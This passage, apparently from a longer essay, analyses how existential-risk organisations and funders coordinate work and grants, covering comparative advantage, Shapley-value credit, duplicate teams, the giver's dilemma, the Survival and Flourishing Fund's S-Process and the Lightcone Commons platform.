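Once the organisations in a field have money and know roughly when to spend it, they still have to decide who does what. Two groups may both write plans for feeding people in a nuclear winter while nobody plans for the loss of electricity, even if each group chose sensibly given what it knew.

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, a guide to coordination, contrasts two ways of choosing. In the "single-player" approach, an organisation assumes that everyone else will carry on as they are, and takes the best opportunity left over. In the portfolio approach, a name that comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, it starts with the whole group and takes three steps:

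1. List the opportunities open to the group that are good enough to be worth taking.
2. Work out the ideal way to spread the group's people over them.
3. Ask what it can do itself to bring the group closer to that ideal over the next few years.

The single-player approach works well when other organisations won't react to the decision. A small charity can treat a health ministry's budget as fixed if the ministry doesn't know the charity exists. But the approach can mislead organisations that share aims and talk to one another, because they do react to each other's decisions.

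*The value of coordination*, an earlier essay by 80,000 Hours, gives an example from the organisation's own hiring. Several candidates for a research job did not join because they thought somebody equally good would take it. Somebody did, but he left his post as head of the Centre for Effective Altruism to do so. A colleague at the Global Priorities Project then moved half his time into that post, so the project had to look for a new director. If one of the earlier candidates had accepted, two organisations would have avoided a disruptive change of leadership.

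The portfolio approach also gives people a reason to work on different problems even when they agree on which is worst. 80,000 Hours belongs to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and has made a rough guess at how the movement should ideally divide its effort. It would put 40% into the most effective problem area, 23% into the next one or two, 12% into research on priorities, 15% into neglected areas that might become more important, and 10% into areas with a high chance of success. It says any of these figures could easily change by 10 percentage points or more.

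Two reasons for organisations to spread out are that returns diminish and that a whole group can use what one member learns. If a team finds that a promising way of sterilising air does not work, no other team has to try it. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests, as a very rough rule of thumb, that the group spend between 5% and 30% of its resources on gaining information.

The second step is the hardest, because organisations that disagree about facts or values will have different ideal allocations. They can still coordinate where their aims overlap, such as on emergency food supplies.

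The third step can also go wrong if organisations take it without talking. Suppose five organisations notice that nobody is planning for a loss of electricity, and one team would be enough. If all five move, four of them are wasted. If each moves with a probability of one in five, the chance that exactly one does so is

5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 41%,

and there is a 33% chance that nobody moves at all. A single message in which one organisation claims the job would do much better than either.

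### Comparative advantage

An organisation can be the best in its field at a task and still do more good by leaving it to someone else. Suppose two biosecurity organisations each test masks and write briefings for governments, and organisation A is better at both. In a year, A could complete 12 mask studies or 6 briefings, while organisation B could complete 4 of either.

The field needs six briefings this year. If A writes all of them because it is better at writing briefings, B completes four studies. If B writes four of the briefings and A writes the other two, A spends a third of its year on briefings and has time for eight studies, so the field gets twice as many studies.

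This works because B gives up only one study to produce a briefing, while A gives up two. B therefore has a comparative advantage in briefings. Personal fit, by contrast, compares a person with the people who usually do a job, regardless of who else is in the group.

Comparative advantage can also affect which risk somebody works on. 80,000 Hours describes a person who thinks AI is more dangerous than pandemics but has trained as a doctor. If they ignored what others were doing, they might switch to machine learning. But the group also needs people who understand biology, and a doctor is likely to be one of its best candidates. Greg Lewis, who wrote 80,000 Hours' guide to catastrophic biological risks, chose his subject partly for this reason.

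The gains from specialising depend on both organisations doing it. If A stops writing briefings and B keeps dividing its year equally, the field gets two briefings instead of six. A should therefore ask B about its plans before changing its own. If A can't ask, it should give less weight to comparative advantage and more to what it does well regardless of what others do.

Specialists get better at their own work with practice, but their other skills can fade. After five years of writing briefings, B may write six a year but no longer be able to run a laboratory. 80,000 Hours suggests that people specialise one or two steps further than they would if they were acting alone. It also points out that people can't easily predict which specialists a field will need. Anthropologists, for example, played a major part in fighting Ebola because they understood the burial practices that were spreading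 it.

### Does the group have to be the agent?

The portfolio approach encourages people to think of a group almost as a single decision-maker. In *Doing good together*, a 2017 talk with the same title as the 80,000 Hours guide, Greaves argues that coordination doesn't require this. She separates two claims that are easy to confuse.

Greaves rejects a claim she calls collectivism, that people who ask only what difference they can make as individuals will miss the case for large joint efforts. For example, one more person on a march of 250,000 seems to change nothing, although the march as a whole may change the law. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made a criticism of this kind when she called effective altruism "profoundly individualistic". Greaves does accept that individuals should consider talking to other people and making plans with them.

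Her main example is a supermarket that orders 25 more chickens whenever it sells the 25th, 50th, 75th and so on. Most customers who buy a chicken cause no deaths at all. But since none of them knows how many other people will buy one, each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order. The expected number of deaths from buying a chicken is

(24/25 × 0) + (1/25 × 25) = 1,

the same as if the customer had bought it from a farmer who killed it on the spot. In the same way, an organisation that joins a campaign for a treaty on engineered pathogens has a small chance of making a very large difference.

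Greaves admits that the argument fails if people know exactly where the threshold is and how many others will take part. Each could then be certain of making no difference, although together they make a large one. She finds it implausible that anyone on a political march knows this much. But partial knowledge can also weaken the argument. If ten organisations support the treaty and everyone is sure it needs hundreds, the eleventh adds much less than an average share of the benefit.

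Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, show how hard the calculation can be in practice. Charity evaluators often assume that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last one, but this assumption fails when benefits arrive all at once. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Anyone judging the campaign against it by its early results would have seen almost no benefit. Greaves's approach could handle this case in principle, but using it requires probabilities for a tipping point that nobody can locate beforehand.

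Some philosophers object to individualism for a different reason. Collins (2019), in *Beyond individualism*, argues that groups such as states can have moral duties of their own, and that these create duties for their members. A citizen of a powerful democracy might have so many of these duties that they have little room for projects they choose themselves. Greaves's calculation does not address this objection, because it concerns the difference a person makes and not who has the duty.

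Collins thinks individuals should signal that they are willing to coordinate. Suppose a project needs two organisations, and each will join only if it expects the other to. Both could correctly calculate that joining alone achieves nothing, and so stay out. One phone call might be enough to start the project, and an individual looking for ways to make a difference can make that call. 80,000 Hours thinks such deadlocks are rare for this reason, except when neither side knows the joint project is possible.

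### Who gets the credit

When a result needs two organisations, each can truthfully claim all of it, as the donor and the ministry could with the eleventh airport. If the result is worth 100, their counterfactual impacts add up to 200. If either could have achieved it alone, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, and nobody seems responsible. These figures cause problems when organisations use them to choose projects or compete for funding.

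*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each have $1,000 to give. They can jointly fund a project worth 15, or each fund a separate project worth 10. If they fund the joint project, each can claim an impact of 15, because it would have failed if either had not contributed. If they fund separate projects, each can claim only 10, even though the two projects together do more good (20 instead of 15).

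Once Alice has committed her money to the joint project, Bob does more good by completing it than by leaving it half funded. Their mistake was failing to agree beforehand to fund the separate projects instead, though people who were each trying to report the largest impact would not have wanted to agree to that.

Sempere recommends the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the people who produced it. Each participant's share is the average of what they add to the total when they join, taken over every possible order in which the participants could join one at a time.

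If both organisations are necessary, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each is first in half of the possible orders, so each gets

(0 + 100) / 2 = 50.

If either organisation alone would be enough, the first to join adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 50. Alice and Bob would each get 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the separate ones, so the better plan now looks better to both.

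The Shapley value is the only method of dividing a total among participants that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, equivalent participants must get equal shares, and a participant who never adds anything must get nothing. Each participant's shares from two separate pieces of work must also add up to their share from doing both.

The method also shows which contributors are scarce. If an organisation creates a job worth 100 and three equally good people with nothing else to do apply for it, the organisation gets credit for 75 and each applicant for 8.33. If only one person applied, the organisation and the applicant would each get credit for 50.

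*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* is right that overcounting or undercounting contributions leads to worse decisions. But it goes too far in calling the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperation, because the Shapley value is a way to divide credit, which isn't enough to decide what to do next.

Suppose one organisation is already doing a job worth 100 and needs no help. A second organisation could do the same job or start another project worth 30. It would get a larger Shapley share from repeating the job (50) than from the other project (30), even though only the other project would add any value.

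Defenders reply that this misuses the method. If the first organisation has already committed to the work, the calculation should treat that work as fixed, and the second organisation then gets no credit for repeating it. This is a good answer, but it makes the Shapley value the same as ordinary counterfactual impact. The main difficulty is deciding which of the other organisations' choices are still open.

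Organisations can find it hard to decide how to divide work, because they make similar choices every year. If one of them always waits to see what the others will commit to, the others may learn to wait too. Donors face the same temptation to wait when they all want to fund the same charities.

The shares also depend on who counts as a single participant. In Sempere's example, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity that sends out reminders raises the number to 3.5 million. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, even though its work is the same. An organisation could also game the method. If two organisations share a result equally, one of them could raise its share from a half to two thirds by splitting into two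 necessary teams.

Finally, the calculation requires knowing what every possible combination of participants would have achieved. Ten organisations can form 1,024 combinations, including the empty one. Côté and Steuwer point out that when benefits depend on an unknown tipping point, nobody has this information. The calculation is much easier for a water treatment plant, where the engineers know the construction cost. Work on existential risks seems closer to the tipping-point case.

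80,000 Hours says it has not yet evaluated whether Shapley values have the right properties. When several organisations depend on one another, it recommends adding up all their costs and benefits to see whether the combined work is worth doing, and then using judgement to divide the credit. Choosing the plan before dividing the credit seems right, because Alice and Bob can see that 20 is more than 15 without knowing what share each will get.

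### When a second team is worth having

Sometimes a field needs only one success, such as a single design for a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses. Suppose each team that tries has a 20% chance of succeeding, and the teams' chances are independent. The first team adds 0.20 to the chance that somebody succeeds. The second helps only if the first fails, so it adds

0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

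The third helps only if both of the others fail, so it raises the chance of at least one success by 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8 percentage points, to 48.8%.

If the three approaches always succeed or fail together, the second and third teams add nothing to the chance of success. Most real cases probably lie between this and full independence. Suppose all three designs rely on the same theory of immunity, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each team independently has a 40% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each team still has a 20% chance overall, but the second and third add less than they would if the approaches were independent.

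| Increase in the chance of success | Independent approaches | Same theory, separate work | Approaches that fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second team | 16% | 12% | 0% |
| Third team | 12.8% | 7.2% | 0% |
| All three | 48.8% | 39.2% | 20% |

Before paying for a second team, a funder should therefore ask what could make both teams fail. They might use the same data or buy from the same supplier, or their leaders might have trained under the same professor. A second team with an independent approach but only a 15% chance of success would add 0.8 × 0.15 = 12 percentage points to the chance that at least one team succeeds. That is as much as a team with a 20% chance of success would add if it relied on the same theory as the first.

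The extra chance of success also has to justify the money spent on it. If a success would remove 0.1 percentage points of existential risk, an independent second team would remove 0.016 points in expectation, and a third would remove a further 0.0128. A funder who could remove 0.014 points by spending the cost of one team elsewhere should fund the second team but not the third.

When there is time, the funder can wait and start the second team only if the first fails. This gives the same 36% chance of success but uses 1.8 teams on average instead of 2, and the second team can learn from the first one's mistakes. Running the teams at the same time makes more sense if the danger might arrive before a second attempt could finish.

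Duplication often looks worse afterwards than it did beforehand. If all three teams succeed, any one of them will turn out to have been unnecessary, even though each started with a 12.8% chance of being the only one to succeed. A funder who stopped funding every team that proved unnecessary would discourage the attempts that protect the field when the most promising team fails.

### Merge, specialise, replicate or compete

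The two independent teams have a 36% chance that at least one succeeds, so they should merge only if the combined team would have a better chance, for example because one has the laboratory and the other has the best ideas. A merger might also save money, but one bad decision could then stop all the work.

Splitting a team, unlike adding a new one, brings in no new people. Suppose a team of 12 has nine researchers and three people who manage staff and raise money, and it has a 20% chance of success. It then splits into two teams of six, each with four researchers and two managers. If the chance of success is proportional to the number of researchers, each new team has an 8.9% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 17%, slightly worse than before. But if the chance grows with the square root of the number of researchers, each new team has a 13.3% chance, and the chance that at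 least one succeeds is 25%. A split is therefore most useful when extra researchers add little to a large team and the new teams would try different approaches.

Specialising works best when a project has several necessary parts. Suppose a system for detecting new pathogens needs a cheap sensor and software to interpret its readings. A team that spends all its time on one part has a 60% chance of completing it, while a team that divides its time has a 30% chance of completing each. If two teams specialise in different parts, they have a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of completing the system. If both teams divide their time and share their results, they have a 51% chance of completing each part and a 26% chance of completing the system. Overlapping work would be better if a team that divides its time had more than about a 37% chance of completing each part.

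Replication repeats work that seems to have succeeded, to find out whether it really did. Suppose a new air filter has a 70% chance of being effective, and a laboratory test gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the test is positive, the chance that the filter is effective rises to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 90%.

A second positive test raises the chance that the filter works to 97%, so the chance of relying on a useless filter falls from about 10% to less than 3%. If the second test is negative, the chance that the filter works goes back to 70%. These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. If both laboratories use the same faulty instrument, the second result adds no information. Replication therefore needs a team that asks the same question but could make different mistakes. It is worth paying for if a different answer would change somebody's decision,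 as it would for a government about to buy a million filters.

Competition makes sense when people can compare the results and choose the better provider. 80,000 Hours says it would be happy to see other organisations offer career advice. A user who gets poor advice from one could then go to another. A field with two providers also keeps working if one closes. But rivals spend time raising money for overlapping work, and they may hide what they learn. Competition is most dangerous when one careless attempt can harm everyone, because each extra team then adds to the risk.

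### What the research literature shows

The best count of academic work on these risks comes from Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*. In July 2024 they searched an open database for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They grouped the documents by shared references and removed groups on unrelated subjects, such as patients' illnesses. That left 1,105 documents in ten groups, whose subjects include AI, climate change, pandemics, governance and food security.

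The field grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, although some of these mention the risks only in passing. The search also missed any work that uses neither phrase, which probably includes much of the technical research on AI safety. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of the publications.

The clusters are distinct, but all share at least a few references with one another, although some share very few. The AI and climate change clusters overlap most with the cluster of founding texts. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, even though people have studied it for about as long as climate change. No journal covers the whole field. For example, *Futures* is among the main journals only for the founding texts, while *AI & Society* is among them for AI and for a cluster on reasoning about risk. A researcher who reads the journals in one area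 could easily miss similar work in another.

This does not show whether the field duplicates too much or too little. Two papers with the same references might repeat each other, or one might correct the other. If they have no references in common, the work might be sensibly divided, or the two groups might not know about each other. To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to read the papers and compare their aims.

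The bibliometric study is more useful for finding places where independent checks are scarce. Most clusters have many different authors, but a small group has written most of the papers among the founding texts and especially in food security. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published more than anyone else in the field, and several of the disputed estimates for resilient foods come from Denkenberger, of ALLFED, and his colleagues. A new team with no connection to ALLFED would probably add more by checking those estimates than by joining a crowded area. The study itself isn't fully independent of ALLFED, since its lead author works there.

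Researchers may also respond to events without anyone directing them. In 2020, the total number of documents in the study fell, but the number about pandemics rose. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers may have moved to pandemics because of Covid. If so, at least some of them can change subjects within a year. The data can't show whether the right people moved, or whether they left something important undone.

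### Whether AI safety needs more organisations

One reason to found more AI safety organisations is that they can try different approaches in parallel. Nobody knows which approach will keep a very capable AI system under control, so ten teams with different ideas may have a much better chance of succeeding than one large team with a single idea. New organisations can also employ people whom existing ones don't have the capacity to manage, and work on problems that existing ones have overlooked.

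Duplication is harder to justify when the new organisation takes its staff from an existing one. If a founder leaves a good research team and hires three of its members, the field gains a second approach but the first becomes weaker. The new organisation also needs its own leader, accounts and fundraiser. In 2023, Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for funding somebody to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training. It had found that new organisations often led to complications that academic grants did not, particularly when the founders were young or inexperienced.

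The funder has since become much keener on new organisations, as Project Tailwind shows, though its large grant to Resolution suggests that it isn't simply choosing many small teams over a few large ones. Staff time now limits its giving more than money does, which probably explains part of the change. Under this limit, a new organisation takes little money from existing ones and mainly uses up the time of founders, managers and grantmakers.

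Supporters and opponents of new organisations may therefore disagree less than they seem to. A new group is easiest to justify if it tries an independent approach and its founders would otherwise do something much less useful, and hardest to justify if it repeats an existing group's approach with that group's staff. Comparing what founders and early employees did in the following years with what similar people did at established organisations would be a better test than counting organisations, which does not distinguish between these cases. However, so few people start such groups that the answer might not be clear.

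### Shared tools

Organisations can't divide work sensibly unless they know what the others are doing. 80,000 Hours calls the systems that provide this information "community infrastructure" and argues that they become more valuable as a group grows. A tool that makes everyone 1% more effective does as much good as adding 10 people to a group of 1,000, or 100 people to a group of 10,000. 80,000 Hours set up a job board in 2017, when word of mouth was no longer enough, and the board now lists thousands of roles. The number of listings shows demand for the service, but not how many people found better jobs because of it.

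Field maps list who is working on what. Besides the study by Jehn and colleagues, they include a bibliography of existential risk research that volunteers built with machine learning, and a survey of experts' views on neglected risks. Such maps can be cheap. Matt Putz, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reported that the funder planned to give the research group Arb $5,000 for an overview of AI safety in 2024, on top of about $10,000 that Arb had already raised. If the overview saved 1,000 people an hour of searching each, it would cost about $15 per hour saved. Putz considered it valuable, especially for newcomers, but did not say how many people would use it.

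A joint research agenda lists the questions that a field most needs to answer. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, for instance, includes questions about coordination itself. Agendas can stop groups from neglecting a question that falls between two subjects, but a list of questions alone could make duplication worse. If everyone reads the same list and starts with the first item, they are in the same position as the five organisations that all noticed the missing electricity plan. A useful agenda would also record who has taken on each question and when they expect to finish.

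If five funders each require an application that takes two days, a common funding call with one shared form could save applicants eight days per project. The funders could still make their decisions separately. If all five relied on the same reviewer, one mistake could leave a good project without funding, just as several teams that rely on the same theory can fail together.

People can misunderstand even a single funder's call. Arb's overview was eligible for an open call that Coefficient Giving already had running, but the funder came across the project only because Austin Chen had written about it. Chen had known vaguely about the call but hadn't thought it would apply, because the examples seemed to be about reaching the public and he assumed the funder preferred grants of at least $100,000. He also expected the form to take between three hours and two days, and the answer to take three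 months. Putz replied that his team made many smaller grants and would probably have answered much sooner. Chen suggested that the funder publish examples of past grants with their sizes and say how long the form should take.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of the tools described here reduces accidental duplication. The bibliometric study is the only one with published systematic measurements, and they cover publications and citations. The evidence on the others is limited to costs, numbers of listings and single cases like Arb's. A funder could start measuring duplication by asking every applicant to name the most similar project they know of, then checking the answers against a field map. If many applicants had missed a close match, the funder could tell them about it before they started work and record how many changed their plans.

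## How funders can avoid paying twice or leaving gaps

Funders who know about the same good project can still leave it short of money, because each would rather the other paid. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, described this problem in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (GiveWell, 2014), using the example of two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If one learns that the other will pay, the first can give nothing and spend the money elsewhere, so each gains by hiding their plans and waiting. Donors therefore want to be last, whereas investors, as the donor platform Lightcone Commons points out, want to be first into a good company because early money buys a larger share of it.

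Some invented figures show what this can cost. A vaccine project needs $1 million, and two donors each value its success at 10. Each also has a second choice that is worth 6 to them and nothing to the other. If one donor funds the vaccine, that donor gets 10 and the other gets 16. If both wait, they each get 6. Should they decide without talking, neither can gain by changing plans when each funds the vaccine with a probability of 40%, because waiting is then worth

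(0.4 × 16) + (0.6 × 6) = 10,

the same as paying. The vaccine then has a 36% chance of getting nothing and a 16% chance of getting twice what it needs. If the donors agree to pay half each, both get 10 + 3 = 13.

Karnofsky also thought the donors should be honest and split the cost equally. Michelle Hutchinson suggested in a comment that donors with similar values could do even better by pooling what they know and choosing the next project together.

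### What displacement costs

The cost of funding displacement depends on where the displaced money goes. If a fraction d of a gift displaces other money, each dollar is worth

(1 − d) × a + d × b,

where a is the value of a dollar at the chosen charity and b is its value wherever the other donor sends the displaced money. With d at 0.8, a at 1 and b at 0.7, the gift does 76% as much good as it seems to. But a donor who sees no value in the other donor's alternative should put b at zero, which leaves only 20%. Displacement is therefore a small problem between donors who agree and a large one between donors who don't.

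When GiveWell advised Good Ventures, Good Ventures was giving slightly more to GiveWell's recommended charities than GiveWell expected from all individual donors combined. If Good Ventures had waited until the end of December and topped up each charity to its target, individual donors would have had no influence over which charity got more, so it announced its grants before the main giving season. GiveWell also chose not to publish frequent running totals, because they would have helped donors hold back to see whether others would fill the gap. It would only make an announcement when a charity seemed sure to reach the most money it could use well.

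A harder case involved SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while a donor planning to give $1 million put the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the donor's plan, it would have directed $1 million less to SCI, leaving it with about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell set its target halfway between, at $6.8 million, so half of the donor's gift displaced other money.

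A commenter, David Barry, proposed weighting the two totals by how much money each side controlled, which gives about $6.5 million and would have displaced more of the gift. GiveWell's compromise was more favourable to the smaller party, but the donor would still have done better by saying nothing.

### Ways of sharing a gap

A large donor can follow several rules. In the table, a project needs $1 million and a small donor is considering giving $100,000.

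| What the large donor does | What the gift adds to the project | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fills whatever gap remains | $0 | Small donors have a reason to wait or hide their plans |
| Pays half the gap, whatever others do | $100,000 this year | The project may fall short if few others give |
| Tops the project up to $600,000 | $0 if other gifts total $600,000 or less, $100,000 if they already exceed it | Only gifts above the threshold add anything |
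| Matches other gifts one to one, up to $500,000 | $200,000 if the match is genuine | The large donor might have given the money anyway |
| Agrees amounts with the other donors | Whatever they agree | Negotiation takes time and leaves out anyone who isn't there |

Filling the gap also gives charities bad incentives. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, argues in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) that donors who insist on being the "funder of last resort" reward charities for putting their best work in danger. A charity that spends its secure money on minor projects can tell such a donor that its most important project will close without more funding, while one that protects its most important project first has only less urgent work left to show.

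The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried matching in 2025, partly to make its grantees less dependent on it. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a programme in which applicants could take some of their funding as a pledge to match outside gifts, at rates such as 0.5 to 1, 1 to 1 or 3 to 1. At 3 to 1, an outside gift of $100,000 would release $300,000. The fund's algorithm evaluated these applicants more favourably because it also counted the outside money.

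That is fair only if the outside money is new to the field. If another AI safety donor triggers the match by moving $100,000 from a similar project, the matched project gains $400,000 but the field gains at most $300,000. If the fund would have given the $300,000 anyway, the field gains nothing.

Open negotiation works on a large scale outside existential risk. In October 2025, 35 rich families in The Audacious Project met in California and committed $1.03 billion to more than a dozen non-profits, according to the Associated Press' *TED's Audacious Project raised $1B from donors in 2 days* (2026). They decided the amounts at the meeting, and many gave more than they had to because of what others committed. This reverses the usual incentive to give less when others give more. But each family had to be willing to give at least $10 million, and the organisers had spent more than a year choosing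 and preparing the applicants, which would be expensive for a $50,000 research grant.

Funders can also pool their money and run one competition. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 applications for its first open call and chose 12, which shared $5.44 million, as Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports. In AI safety, a coalition called the Alignment Project has raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. Pooling prevents members from paying twice for the same work out of the shared fund, but an applicant the pool rejects may lose several possible funders at once.

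### Gaps that carry over

When a large donor splits a funding gap with small donors, the small donors' gifts may avoid displacing the large donor's money only within a single year, as Shulman (2016) points out in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging*. The large donor's grant that year doesn't depend on what small donors give. But if the project still needs the money next year, an early gift leaves a smaller gap for the large donor to split.

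Suppose a laboratory costs $8 million to build, and a large donor pays half of the remaining funding gap each year. A small donor gives $1 million in the first year, and nobody else gives anything.

| By the end of | Large donor's total without the gift | Large donor's total with the gift | Share of the gift displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $4m | $4m | 0% |
| Year 2 | $6m | $5.5m | 50% |
| Year 3 | $7m | $6.25m | 75% |
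| Year 4 | $7.5m | $6.625m | 87.5% |

In the long run, the gift displaces almost an equal amount of other funding. But the laboratory gets its money sooner, which could matter a great deal if the danger is close.

A conference that must take place this spring is different, because its funding gap disappears once the date has passed. Most cases fall somewhere in between. GiveWell accepted some displacement from year to year, arguing that the link was weak because its forecasts were rough and Good Ventures usually gave round sums. Small donors can reduce displacement by choosing one-off opportunities.

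### Donors with different values

Even completely unselfish donors can end up with a result they all dislike. This is a version of the public goods problem that leads countries to spend too little on safety.

Imagine two funders with $3 million each. One cares most about AI safety and the other about global health. Each values a dollar spent on their favourite cause at 3, a dollar spent on preparing for pandemics at 2, and a dollar spent on the other's favourite at nothing. If each funds their favourite, the spending is worth 3 × 3 = 9 to each of them. If both fund pandemic preparation, their combined $6 million is worth 6 × 2 = 12 to each.

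Yet neither funder will choose pandemics on their own. If one does while the other sticks to their favourite cause, the first gets only 6 and the other gets 9 + 6 = 15. Whatever the other does, each funder gains 3 by going back to their favourite. Knowing each other's plans helps in the giver's dilemma, but it doesn't help here because the funders need an agreement that both will keep.

An agreement to fund a shared cause instead of separate favourites benefits two funders with equal budgets if each values the shared cause more than half as much as their favourite. With ten such funders, each with a different favourite, each needs to value it only more than a tenth as much. Disagreement about facts can also leave a shared cause unfunded. Two funders who both want only to prevent extinction, but disagree about which danger is the largest, can both fail to fund a measure that is useful against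 many dangers.

By this argument, donors who look for neglected causes may be taking advantage of everyone who pays for popular ones. Climate work, for example, serves people with many different values, so a donor who leaves it to others and funds a personal favourite gains from their contributions. But almost everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction, and governments also underfund work to reduce it, so a donor who fills this gap is probably contributing to a public good rather than taking advantage of others.

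### How the S-Process works

The S-Process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses, tries to get donors and their advisers to state their preferences in enough detail that software can coordinate their grants. It has roughly six steps:

1. Funders choose people to act as recommenders, and organisations apply for money.
2. For each application they evaluate, recommenders draw a curve showing how much good they think each further dollar would do.
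3. Recommenders read one another's notes, discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. Funders state how much they value putting each further dollar under each recommender's control.
5. The algorithm lets recommenders take turns, each giving a small amount to whichever project they now value most, given what it has already received.
6. When the money runs out, the totals become the recommended grants.

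The algorithm compares each recommender's scores only with that person's other scores, so doubling all of them gives a recommender no extra influence.

In this example, two recommenders, X and Y, each control $200,000 and give $100,000 per turn. The table shows how much they value each successive $100,000.

| Project | X's values: first, second, third | Y's values: first, second, third |
|---|---|---|
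| Mask testing | 10, 8, 3 | 9, 5, 2 |
| Emergency food plan | 6, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| AI model testing | 2, 1, 0 | 7, 6, 1 |

If X and Y acted separately, X would give everything to masks, and Y would split its money between masks and AI. Masks would get $300,000, although neither thinks the third $100,000 would do much good.

With the S-Process, Y goes first and gives $100,000 to masks. X also chooses masks, valuing the second $100,000 at 8. Y values a third $100,000 for masks at only 2 and chooses AI testing instead. X gives the last $100,000 to the food plan. Masks get $200,000 and the other two projects get $100,000 each. X values this result at 26 and Y at 24.

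Y could do better by lying. If Y claimed that the first $100,000 for masks was worth 6 instead of 9, Y would put both turns into AI testing, and X would pay for all $200,000 of the mask work. The result would be worth 27 instead of 24 by Y's real values, but 21 instead of 26 by X's. Smaller turns make it less important who goes first, but they don't remove the incentive to understate the value of work that someone else will fund.

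Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, accepts that people can game the system to some extent, but says it would be obvious if they did. This is plausible in a small group whose members explain their scores and expect to work together again. But if nobody has time to read the explanations, a member could easily lower a score from 9 to 6 without anyone noticing.

In the fund's 2026 round, recommenders faced more than 200 applications after the fund had removed those without an initial endorsement. They were supposed to spend 30 hours on the round, which left about nine minutes per application and no time for meetings. Zvi spent more than that and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt "starved for time". He complained that the procedures made recommenders return to every application several times to little purpose, and that nobody could keep so many in mind at once. But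 he thought well of the process overall, and better software was already helping by the end of the round.

The S-Process also can't coordinate grants made outside it. When Lightspeed Grants ran a round at the same time as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the two rounds had similar applicants but different recommenders, and Jaan Tallinn was the largest funder of both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had to work out which grants overlapped. In reporting how much each process had recommended, it counted the shared money as Lightspeed's, but in reporting who would pay, it counted that money as its own or a sister organisation's.

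### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons opened the S-Process to more donors in 2026. Oliver Habryka and his team at Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, run the platform. Habryka (2026) invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to take part. Funders can choose projects themselves, follow the platform's evaluators or bring their own.

Each funder states the order in which it would spend its money. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much they are giving in the round. If one is giving $6 million and the other $3 million, they pay $600,000 and $300,000 towards a $900,000 project. If the larger funder thinks the project should get only $600,000, they split that amount in the same proportion, paying $400,000 and $200,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $300,000 alone, bringing its total to $500,000.

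The platform charges 3% on top of each grant, and evaluators get 2% of the money that goes through them, with lower rates for very large donors. At the full rates, the fees on a $900,000 grant total $45,000. Paying evaluators should attract good people who would otherwise have no time. But it pays them for attracting money rather than for being right, so an evaluator whose views reassure donors may earn more than a better one who unsettles them.

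Funders can see almost all the evaluations and try out different allocations before they commit anything. If one changes a budget near the end, the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves the result. Funders must then pay within two months, or they can't take part again. This deals with much of the giver's dilemma, because no funder can secretly change their decision after seeing the others' final ones.

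The proportional rule lets a funder reduce its share of the costs by putting less money into the round. The $6 million funder could put in only $3 million and spend the rest privately on projects that no one else wants to fund. Each funder would then pay $450,000 for the shared project, saving the larger one $150,000. Other donors might notice if they knew how much that funder normally gave, but newcomers have no record of past giving. Lightcone Commons calls the rule imperfect but "good enough".

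The rule also does not solve the problem of funders having different values. In the earlier example, one funder would list AI safety first and the other global health, and the platform would follow both rankings and give nothing to pandemic preparation. The platform splits the cost of projects that several funders already want, but funders would still have to bargain to agree on a shared second choice.

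Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. His tentative list included $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave another $10 million, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. These two would have supplied roughly 60% of the list's total of about $24 million. Lightcone Commons has since settled the first round's grants and published a report on them. The total is a poor measure of success, because most of these donors would probably have given the money away anyway. A better measure would be the number of projects that received money from several funders who would otherwise have waited for one another.

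To reduce the overload of the 2026 round, the platform lets evaluators ignore applications outside their subjects, and Zvi plans to do so. This makes better use of their time, but a project that falls between specialisms may get no proper evaluation. Lightcone's own staff give every application an initial rating of one to five stars. A commenter asked whether these ratings would influence which projects get funded, and they easily could if busy evaluators start with the five-star applications.

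Lightcone Commons can also reward donors for going first. A funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the budget. This gives the early donor a reason to look for projects that others will want, instead of avoiding them for fear of displacement.

### Public databases

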